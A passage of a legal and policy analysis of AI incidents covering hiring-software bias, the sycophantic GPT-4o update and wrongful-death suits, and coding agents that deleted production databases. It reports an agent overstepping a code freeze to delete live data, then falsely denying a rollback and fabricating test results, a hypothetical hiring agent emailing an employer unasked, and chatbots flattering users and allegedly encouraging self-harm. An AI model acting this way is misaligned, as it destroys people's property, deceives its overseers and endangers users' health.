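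Workday disputed causation in two filings on 10 November. It says that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). This is a fair objection to the individual accounts, but a handful of people whom almost every employer rejects cannot show whether rejection rates differ. Workday's more damaging point is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages. The age claim, although the furthest along in procedure, therefore has no such analysis behind it. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminates.

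### An experiment with ten language models

Researchers can test for bias much more directly when they control the applications. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten openly available language models by having them choose whom to call for an interview. Each prompt contained a vacancy and two career profiles, which the researchers generated from American labour-market data for 76 occupations. They changed the name and graduation year on one profile to signal race, sex and age, producing eight versions of an otherwise identical applicant. Each model judged each version 20 times, with the order of the two profiles reversed in half the trials, making 121,600 decisions in total.

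The study also compared the base version of every model, which has only learned to predict text, with the post-trained version, which its developer has trained further to be a useful assistant. All ten post-trained models favoured younger applicants, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. On average, post-training shifted the models 3.6 points against older applicants, and eight of the ten moved in that direction. Post-training also made the models better at choosing by qualifications. In Olmo, a model whose intermediate versions are public, the same stage of training brought both the largest improvement in judging qualifications and the increase in age bias, which the developers presumably did not intend.

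Bone and colleagues then counted the applicants whom at least nine of the ten models chose less than half the time. This group was 5.6% of applicants with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But with the post-trained models, the group included 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, and the researchers attribute that difference to bias.

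The models were fairly small and read structured profiles rather than full CVs, so the results aren't evidence about Workday's tools. They do show a weakness in the four-fifths guideline. If two groups' pass rates are near 50% and differ by five percentage points, the ratio between them is about 0.9, well above the guideline's threshold of 0.8. Each employer's software could therefore meet the guideline while the same older people fail almost everywhere they apply.

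The direction of a bias can also change from one model to another. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each, identical except for the names. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine of them favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. An employer that tested its hiring software in 2023 and has since changed the model therefore knows very little about the software's current bias.

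Even so, bias is the unintended behaviour that risk-based law is best equipped to handle. The AI Act and South Korea's rules on high-impact systems both list hiring as a covered use, so a provider knows in advance that the duties will apply. Bias also infringes a right that the law already protected. And because a provider knows beforehand which groups to compare, it can check for bias before release by running the software on test applications, as both research teams did.

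### The AI Act's route

Point 4 of Annex III covers systems that providers intend for recruitment, including software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also covers systems for decisions about promotion and dismissal. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) places AI agents that screen and rank CVs under the same point. The Act gives the provider duties of its own, so in Europe a vendor like Workday would have those duties whether or not it was legally an agent of its customers.

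Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepare for an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their performance at work. A tool that grades how well an applicant's skills match a job very probably does this, so Workday probably could not claim the exemption by arguing that employers make all the decisions.

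The provider of the software with the ratio of 0.625 would have several duties. Article 9 requires it to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, so it should find the gap before any employer buys the product. Article 10 requires representative data and an examination for biases likely to lead to discrimination. This examination could reveal the cause, perhaps a set of past hires drawn mostly from the second group. Under Article 15, the software must be appropriately accurate, and the provider must declare its level of accuracy in the instructions. If the software keeps learning after release, the provider must also guard against biased results becoming new training data.

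Article 14, on human oversight, probably helps least. It requires that a person be able to understand the system's limits, resist the habit of trusting it and override its output. But a recruiter who reads one ranking at a time cannot see a gap that only appears across hundreds of applicants.

The Act sets no minimum ratio either. Providers choose their own measures and thresholds. The European standard on managing bias, which is meant to guide that choice, was still a working draft in early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. The Act also doesn't require anyone to check whether many employers' systems reject the same people, which is why Bone and colleagues want central regulators to run standard audits across firms.

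None of these duties binds the provider of a biased system until December 2027, or later if the system is already on the market by then and nobody significantly modifies it. Vendors update subscription software often, so many systems will probably lose that extra time, though the rule gives providers some reason to leave old systems unchanged. The Digital Omnibus has already widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. This gives providers more freedom to test for bias, but they have no duty to do so under the high-risk rules.

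In the meantime, a rejected applicant in Europe depends on older law. EU directives prohibit indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Both can lead to a remedy, but usually only if the applicant suspects that software was involved. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a French news report, suggest that American lawsuits are rare because many applicants do not know that employers use AI. The AI Act will require employers to tell applicants once its high-risk rules apply.

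### The American routes

Federal agencies have withdrawn from this field. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) supported Mobley early in his case, citing AI guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law. The order does not stop private claimants from bringing disparate impact claims, so these claims now depend largely on people like Mobley and lawyers willing to spend years on a case.

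Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain an independent bias audit before using an automated hiring tool and every year they continue to use it. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates ratios like the one above for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age or disability, which were two of Mobley's three original grounds. An audit would therefore miss the age bias that Bone and colleagues found. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.625 and keep using the tool, though discrimination law still applies.

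Few employers seem to have published audit reports. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found reports from 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but employers have little reason to fear them if nobody checks for violations. The city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that auditors had reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

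Colorado came closest to the European model but then abandoned it. Its 2024 AI Act would have required users of high-risk systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination from 30 June 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The new law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, though a legal challenge by xAI, still pending in May, could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

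SB 26-189 applies where automated technology materially influences an important decision about a person, such as whether to hire them. Proskauer quotes a definition broad enough to include rankings and scores. Employers will have to give notice before using such a tool, keep records for three years and explain decisions in plain language, and people will gain rights to correct their data and to meaningful human review (Particle.news, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*). An applicant will learn more about her own rejection, but bias shows only in patterns across applicants, and Colorado has dropped the duty that would have made employers look for those patterns.

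Connecticut has taken a simpler step. Since 1 October 2026, Mills reports, employers there cannot use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

### When a hiring agent does something else

Suppose that an AI hiring agent invents a dismissal when summarising an applicant's career, and the employer rejects her. A bias test would probably miss this error. If the agent invents records equally often for every group, the ratio between the groups' selection rates can stay at 1, so a New York audit would find nothing and a disparate-impact claim would fail. Colorado's right of correction could help her from January, but only if she finds out about the false entry.

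The AI Act would handle this error better once its duties start, because they apply to the whole hiring system, not only to its biases. A dismissal invented in a summary is a failure of accuracy, and the required logs should help an investigator trace it. Human oversight also works better here than against bias, because a recruiter can compare the summary with the CV. The GDPR already requires personal data to be accurate and gives applicants a right to have errors corrected.

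Suppose that the agent, without being asked, emails the applicant's current employer for a reference, and the employer had no idea she was leaving. The agent is still a high-risk system because its intended purpose is recruitment. Privacy is a fundamental right, and a provider that gives a recruitment agent access to email could reasonably foresee such a message, so on paper Article 9 applies. But the provider has no ratio to calculate beforehand, the email does not lower any accuracy score, and a human overseer will learn of it too late unless the agent must ask before sending. Limiting the agent's permissions would be much more effective. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits outside the language model, so that the agent cannot send the message whatever the model generates. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot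 currently meet the Act's requirements.

The American hiring rules are of little help here because they cover selection decisions, and an email to an employer is not one. The episode could count as a control incident under the federal agencies' voluntary practices. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to this agent only because its purpose is recruitment. They would not apply to a general office assistant that sent the same email while sorting a recruiter's inbox, unless someone had adapted it for hiring, even though the applicant could lose her job in the same way.

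## Chatbots that flatter and endanger users

The AI Act lists hiring, but not conversation, as a high-risk use. A general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT therefore falls outside the high-risk group, even when a user asks it whether to stop taking a medicine or leave a husband. The best-documented case of a chatbot flattering and endangering users began with a routine software update.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

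On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user rather than give an honest or useful answer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

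OpenAI refines its models through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that tested the changes separately.

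The update passed OpenAI's tests because none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results and user data and released it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned misuse, meaning harm by malicious users. OpenAI did measure some kinds of model misbehaviour, such as deception, but mainly to track progress.

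By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from usage and user feedback that something was wrong with the new version. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

### Training on approval

OpenAI did not want a sycophantic model, and its Model Spec, the public rulebook for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model with clearly different goals from the ones it wanted, which is close to a definition of misalignment.

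But the behaviour came directly from OpenAI's choice to reward approval, which it used as a partial measure of helpfulness. People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, so a model trained on their approval learns to agree, even if nobody instructs it to flatter.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots flatter users in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They gave 11 leading models questions in which people described their own actions, and compared the replies with human ones. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did. On questions from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Reddit readers may be harsher than most people's friends, so the gap could be smaller if the models were compared with a different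 group.

The same researchers ran two experiments with 1,604 people. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. A company that relies on users' ratings will therefore have trouble noticing the problem, and it has a commercial reason not to investigate it closely.

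The sycophancy of the April update can fairly be called unintended, but it was foreseeable. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the launch.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had been using GPT-4o, but he died two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) claims defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, among other things.

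The parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, encouraged him and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement by the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations representing them. ChatGPT blocks requests for copyrighted material, and the parents also allege that OpenAI chose not to use the same technology to stop conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

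On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. In its formal answer in November 2025, the company denied that it had caused the death, partly blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The two sides disagree about whose behaviour was unintended. OpenAI says Adam broke its terms of use, and his parents say its product did things no company should allow. Under product liability law, the parents must prove that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate, and that this caused his death, but not that OpenAI intended any of it. The 100 referrals OpenAI cites may help it in court, but they also give reason to doubt that referrals are enough to protect someone in Adam's position.

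No court has ruled on the allegations, and the litigation could last for years. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Raine is one of the coordinated cases. By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

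One later case concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule, which no doctor had approved, for coming off her medication, and praised her for refusing a blood test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI, which had not yet answered in court, called her death heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February, the day after she reportedly died.

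### The ban on manipulation

The AI Act does not govern the death of a teenager in California, but OpenAI offers ChatGPT in Europe too, and a European family could ask whether Article 5 prohibits a chatbot like this one. The article's first ban has several conditions, all of which must hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
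- The person takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

The word "effect" means that a provider can break the ban without wanting to distort anyone's behaviour, and the preamble adds that the provider need not intend the harm. "Purposefully" is more difficult, because nobody at OpenAI set out to build a manipulative chatbot. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices take a broad view, accepting that a system can learn manipulative techniques its provider never planned, for example by learning to "game" human feedback during training. This describes the April update quite well, but the guidelines do not bind courts.

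Ordinary flattery is unlikely to meet the condition of significant harm. A user who hears that a mediocre business plan is brilliant may lose some money or may just feel pleased. Most of what the April update did would not meet the condition, and the cases that did would be individual tragedies in which the provider disputes the cause.

A second ban in Article 5, on systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, might fit a case like Adam's better. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique. It is an open question whether a chatbot "exploits" a boy's age if it responds to him as it responds to everyone. When OpenAI released the update, both bans had applied since February 2025, but the Act's penalties for breaking them had not yet taken effect.

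### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess. The Code describes this as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at those who make high-stakes decisions. This description fits an election campaign run by AI much better than a chatbot that agrees with a lonely user. GPT-4o had a very large audience, but nobody was using it to distort users' beliefs or behaviour strategically.

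Providers who follow the Code must look for other systemic risks too, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on public health. A model that slightly worsens the judgement of hundreds of millions of people could pose such a risk. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) points out that the Code also directs providers to consider a model's tendency to manipulate or deceive. He doubts that the Code's remedies suit the problem, because a harmful strategy can emerge from a series of individually innocuous messages, and a filter that checks them one at a time may miss it. His argument is about agents, but it applies just as well to a long conversation in which a chatbot gradually becomes more agreeable.

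These duties largely did not affect GPT-4o. The model was on the market before August 2025, so OpenAI had until August 2027 to make it comply, and the company removed it from the consumer app well before then.

Death and serious harm to a person's health count as serious incidents under the Act. The provider of a newer model with systemic risk would have to report such a case to the AI Office within the deadlines set by the Code. The link between the model and the harm can be indirect, but someone has to notice it before the provider can report it. OpenAI could see from its own data that the April update was too flattering, but it has no comparable data on what happens to users after a conversation ends, and may learn of a death only when a family sues. Without a known victim, the update would not have been reportable.

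### Four American laws

California and New York have each passed two laws on chatbots of this kind, and China also has rules on human-like chatbots. The earlier American laws deal mainly with emergencies, and the 2026 laws list things chatbots must not do with children.

| Law | Users protected | What it names | Who can sue | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 (2025) | All | Failure to respond to signs of self-harm; failure to say that the user is not talking to a human | Attorney general | November 2025 |
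| California, SB 243 (2025) | All, with extra duties for known minors | Self-harm content; passing for human; sexual material for minors | Anyone injured by a violation | January 2026 |
| New York, S. 9051-B (2026) | Under 18 | Twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery or sycophancy | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 (2026) | Under 18 | Fourteen behaviours, including excessive praise or flattery | Public prosecutors; children who suffer harm, and their parents | Main duties 1 July 2027 |

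The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not human. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000 per violation.

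New York's first law is similar but narrower. Its definition, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. To be covered, a system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a work tool and falls outside it. California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs, so it is harder to argue that a general chatbot falls outside that law.

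Neither law mentions flattery. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, ChatGPT was already repeatedly making the kind of referral that both laws require.

California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports that it passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Chatbot operators must find out users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child gets no push notifications and can use the chatbot for at most an hour per session and two hours a day. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is also off by default, with some leeway for those aged 16 and over.

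The law then requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from doing fourteen things to a child, which are listed in GovBuddy's reprint of the statute, *SB 1119* (2026). They include encouraging self-harm, discouraging the child from taking a health worry to an adult, simulating romantic interest, encouraging emotional reliance, and giving praise or flattery out of proportion to the context. A negligent violation can cost up to $5,000 per affected child, and an intentional one up to $15,000.

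SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties for known minors. It sets no start date for the deletion, so this presumably takes effect on 1 January 2027, as is usual in California. The new duties begin only in July. For the six months in between, Californian law would still require the crisis protocol, but neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits.

New York's second law is stricter and vaguer. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for tools that cannot leave a narrow subject such as customer service. Operators may not give minors a chatbot whose features generate any of the listed outputs "at any point" in an interaction. These include personal opinions, claims of a relationship with the user, and the use of personal information the user gave more than twelve hours earlier. The text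 provides no defence for operators who took reasonable measures, and each violation can cost $25,000. The attorney general can also seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports the Business Council of New York State's objection that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. That is an exaggeration, since an operator can offer minors a version without the listed features, though building one will be hard. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum makes a more precise complaint in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. She says several categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, California's test of proportion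 clearly allows a chatbot to tell a pupil that her good essay is good, but under New York's law the operator has to guess whether that counts as "flattery".

### Naming one behaviour at a time

These lists cover much that the AI Act's risk classes miss. A regulator in New York will have to show only that ChatGPT produced the output, not that it has a high-risk purpose, that its model exceeds a threshold or that flattery caused anyone significant harm. Operators also know from the lists what to test for. OpenAI released the April update largely because it had no launch test for sycophancy. If SB 1119 had been in force, the company would have found it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable measures to prevent excessive flattery.

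The drawback of such lists is that legislators can include only behaviours they have already seen. California and New York named flattery more than sixteen months after OpenAI withdrew its update. The update also caused other problems, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive action. Neither list names these, although New York's term "sycophancy" may be broad enough to include them. The next bad update may make a chatbot contemptuous, or lead it to nag teenagers about their weight while stopping just short of encouraging an eating disorder.

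Both states tried to allow for this. New York's attorney general can add further features by regulation, but only if they simulate companionship or an interpersonal relationship with the user, or are deceptive to minors. California's approach is more flexible. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess foreseeable physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, whatever behaviour might cause it, and reduce the risks it finds. This requirement uses the same method as the AI Act's high-risk rules but doesn't depend on the chatbot having a high-risk purpose.

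It still depends on the operator's judgement about which updates are substantial. A modification is substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it, so the company might well have skipped the assessment in good faith.

The 2026 lists also cover only users under 18. One argument for this limit is that an adult may knowingly want a chatbot that flatters or flirts, but the April update went to adults too, and many of the lawsuits concern them. SB 1119 requires operators to prevent chatbots from attempting to treat a child's illness, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT behaved in very much this way with their daughter, but the law would not have covered her. For adults, the main American remedies remain product liability and consumer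 protection law. Eight states used consumer protection law to sue OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

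## Coding agents that delete data

A coding agent writes software and runs commands at its user's request, so it can cause damage directly, whereas a flattering chatbot can harm its users only through what they go on to believe and do. In July 2025 and again in April 2026, a commercial coding agent deleted a business's live database.

### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who start software companies. On 12 July 2025 he blogged about using Replit, a service whose AI agent builds apps from plain-language requests, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). He had spent more than $600 on the service within a few days.

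Lemkin had imposed a "code and action freeze", an order to change nothing in the live system. The agent also had an instruction to show him every proposed change before making it. On 18 July he reported that it had deleted his production database anyway. Fortune reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which would return the app and its data to an earlier state, was impossible. It also fabricated test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data, as the blogger Vanlightly recounts. The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start documentation explained that rollbacks also reverse database changes. The lasting loss was therefore small, but if Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data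 he could restore with a feature he was already paying for.

Lemkin believed the agent was attempting a cover-up (SFist, 2025). A cover-up requires a motive, but a language model can also produce a false statement about rollbacks simply because it sounds plausible. The agent's confession that it had "panicked" and committed a "catastrophic failure of judgment" is also poor evidence of a cover-up. Lemkin's question, quoted by Tom's Hardware, already accused it of deleting the database without permission during a freeze, so the model could produce a confession just by affirming the accusation.

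Most of the press coverage relies on Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. The company also introduced separate databases and safer rollbacks, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. Separating the databases is more useful because an agent working on a development copy cannot wipe the live data by mistake, whereas Lemkin's freeze evidently depended on the agent following it.

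The deletion went against the intentions of both Replit, which did not want its agent to destroy a customer's data, and Lemkin, who had explicitly forbidden changes. It was also rogue behaviour in the strict sense, because the agent exceeded a limit without an operator or attacker telling it to.

### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In late April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

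Crane blamed Railway more than the model. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he says Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the live data and let one request delete both without asking for confirmation. Railway had also been promoting coding agents to its customers. PocketOS started rebuilding its records by hand before Railway recovered the data.

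Crane chose the tools, so he has an obvious interest in spreading the blame. But his criticism of Railway is fair, because a careless employee could have caused the same loss with the same request. The incident also affected rental businesses that had never chosen an AI agent. They had bought booking software and had to manage without it for more than a day.

### Serious incidents

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is serious if it causes one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

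- someone's death or serious damage to their health
- a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of EU rules meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer who identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours.

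That interpretation comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for consultation on 26 September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. At the end of May, the Commission still offered only the draft, and it seems not to have published a final version since.

The draft defines a malfunction as any function of the system "not performing as intended", or a failure to achieve the performance that the provider stated in its technical documentation. The Commission's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour". The last of these fits what happened to Lemkin well. The draft does not specify whose intention counts, but the reference to documentation suggests the provider's. On that reading, an agent that ignores a user's freeze has malfunctioned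 only if the provider meant it to obey such orders, as Replit presumably did.

The draft also defines causation broadly. A malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it, even if a human decision came in between. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the analysis, and the patient suffers from the wrong treatment. However, the system must have been used for its intended purpose or in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the cause must not be an unexpected error by the user. Cursor's maker could try to invoke that last condition by arguing that PocketOS should never have let an agent access credentials for its live data.

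The draft's criteria for property damage fit deleted data least well. Damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The cost of repair is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Commission also wants providers to consider whether the damage is permanent, whether it affects people's livelihoods, how it affects related operations, and whether the property has cultural or historical value.

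These tests suit a machine or a building, but a company's database has no purchase price, and the draft does not settle whether data counts as property. If it does, PocketOS has a reasonable argument based on the 30 hours when its database was useless and its customers' businesses suffered. However, the data was recovered, which weakens its case, as it does Lemkin's.

The OECD's AI incident monitor classed the PocketOS deletion as harm to property and communities (OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026)). An AI model generated that entry, and the OECD warns against reporting it as an official view. The OECD's definition of an ordinary AI incident also does not require harm to property to be serious, so the label has little bearing on the European test.

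### Replit under the five tests

Suppose that Lemkin ran SaaStr from Lisbon and that the AI Act's high-risk rules were already in force.

Replit's agent is an AI system because it combines a language model with an interface and tools. Replit is its provider and had placed it on the market. Lemkin was a paying customer using a finished product, not one still in the laboratory, even though he called his project an experiment.

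A coding agent that deletes data would not normally count as high-risk. Neither writing software nor managing a database is a listed high-risk use, and a coding tool is not usually part of a regulated product.

To establish harm, Lemkin would have to argue that his records were property and that a loss he reversed was serious, and he would probably lose. Even if he won, Replit would have no duty under Article 73 to report, investigate or preserve evidence, although its agent did what the Commission describes as unexpected system behaviour. If the model inside the agent posed systemic risk, the model's provider would have a separate reporting duty under Article 55.

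The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) complicate the third test. Under these guidelines, a provider who presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses will be deemed to intend those uses too, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

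The list includes ranking job applicants, but not writing software that ranks them. A company that invites customers to build anything with its agent might still worry about the passage, because some of them will build recruitment software. The passage is a bigger problem for makers of general office assistants, which can sort the applications themselves. These guidelines are also a draft, and the Commission states that they will not be binding.

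The duty to report under Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it applies to practically nobody until December 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed only three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it was not postponed, but one of the postponed sections contains the rules that make a system high-risk.

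The GDPR, an older law, might have required a notification instead. It treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a personal data breach, and records on 1,200 executives are personal data. Replit would have had to tell SaaStr about the breach without undue delay. SaaStr would then have had 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. That exception might well have applied once the records were restored.

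### The same agent in a hospital

Now suppose a hospital uses the agent to maintain its patient records. The agent deletes the records and their backups, doctors treat patients without knowing their allergies, and someone dies.

The death is plainly one of the four harms. The data loss may be a second, because the Commission's draft gives the loss of patient data that nobody can reliably restore as a sign that a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible. But neither harm changes the agent's classification. Annex III lists systems that sort emergency patients by urgency and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, but not systems that maintain a hospital's databases. The death is therefore not reportable under Article 73, unless the supplier's marketing or the hospital's own changes gave the agent a listed purpose.

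A hospital that turned the agent into a triage tool would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the original supplier would normally have to help the hospital comply. But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a supplier is exempt from that duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of coding agents therefore have good reason to include this restriction in their terms.

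The agent could also be high-risk as a safety component of a medical device that needs outside assessment, but the rules for such components start only in August 2028. Even then, Article 73 requires reports about medical devices only for infringements of fundamental rights. The manufacturer would report the patient's death under the EU's medical device rules instead.

### The same agent on a power grid

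Annex III does list safety components in the supply of electricity, a category that seems more likely to cover these agents. But *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the route into it as narrow.

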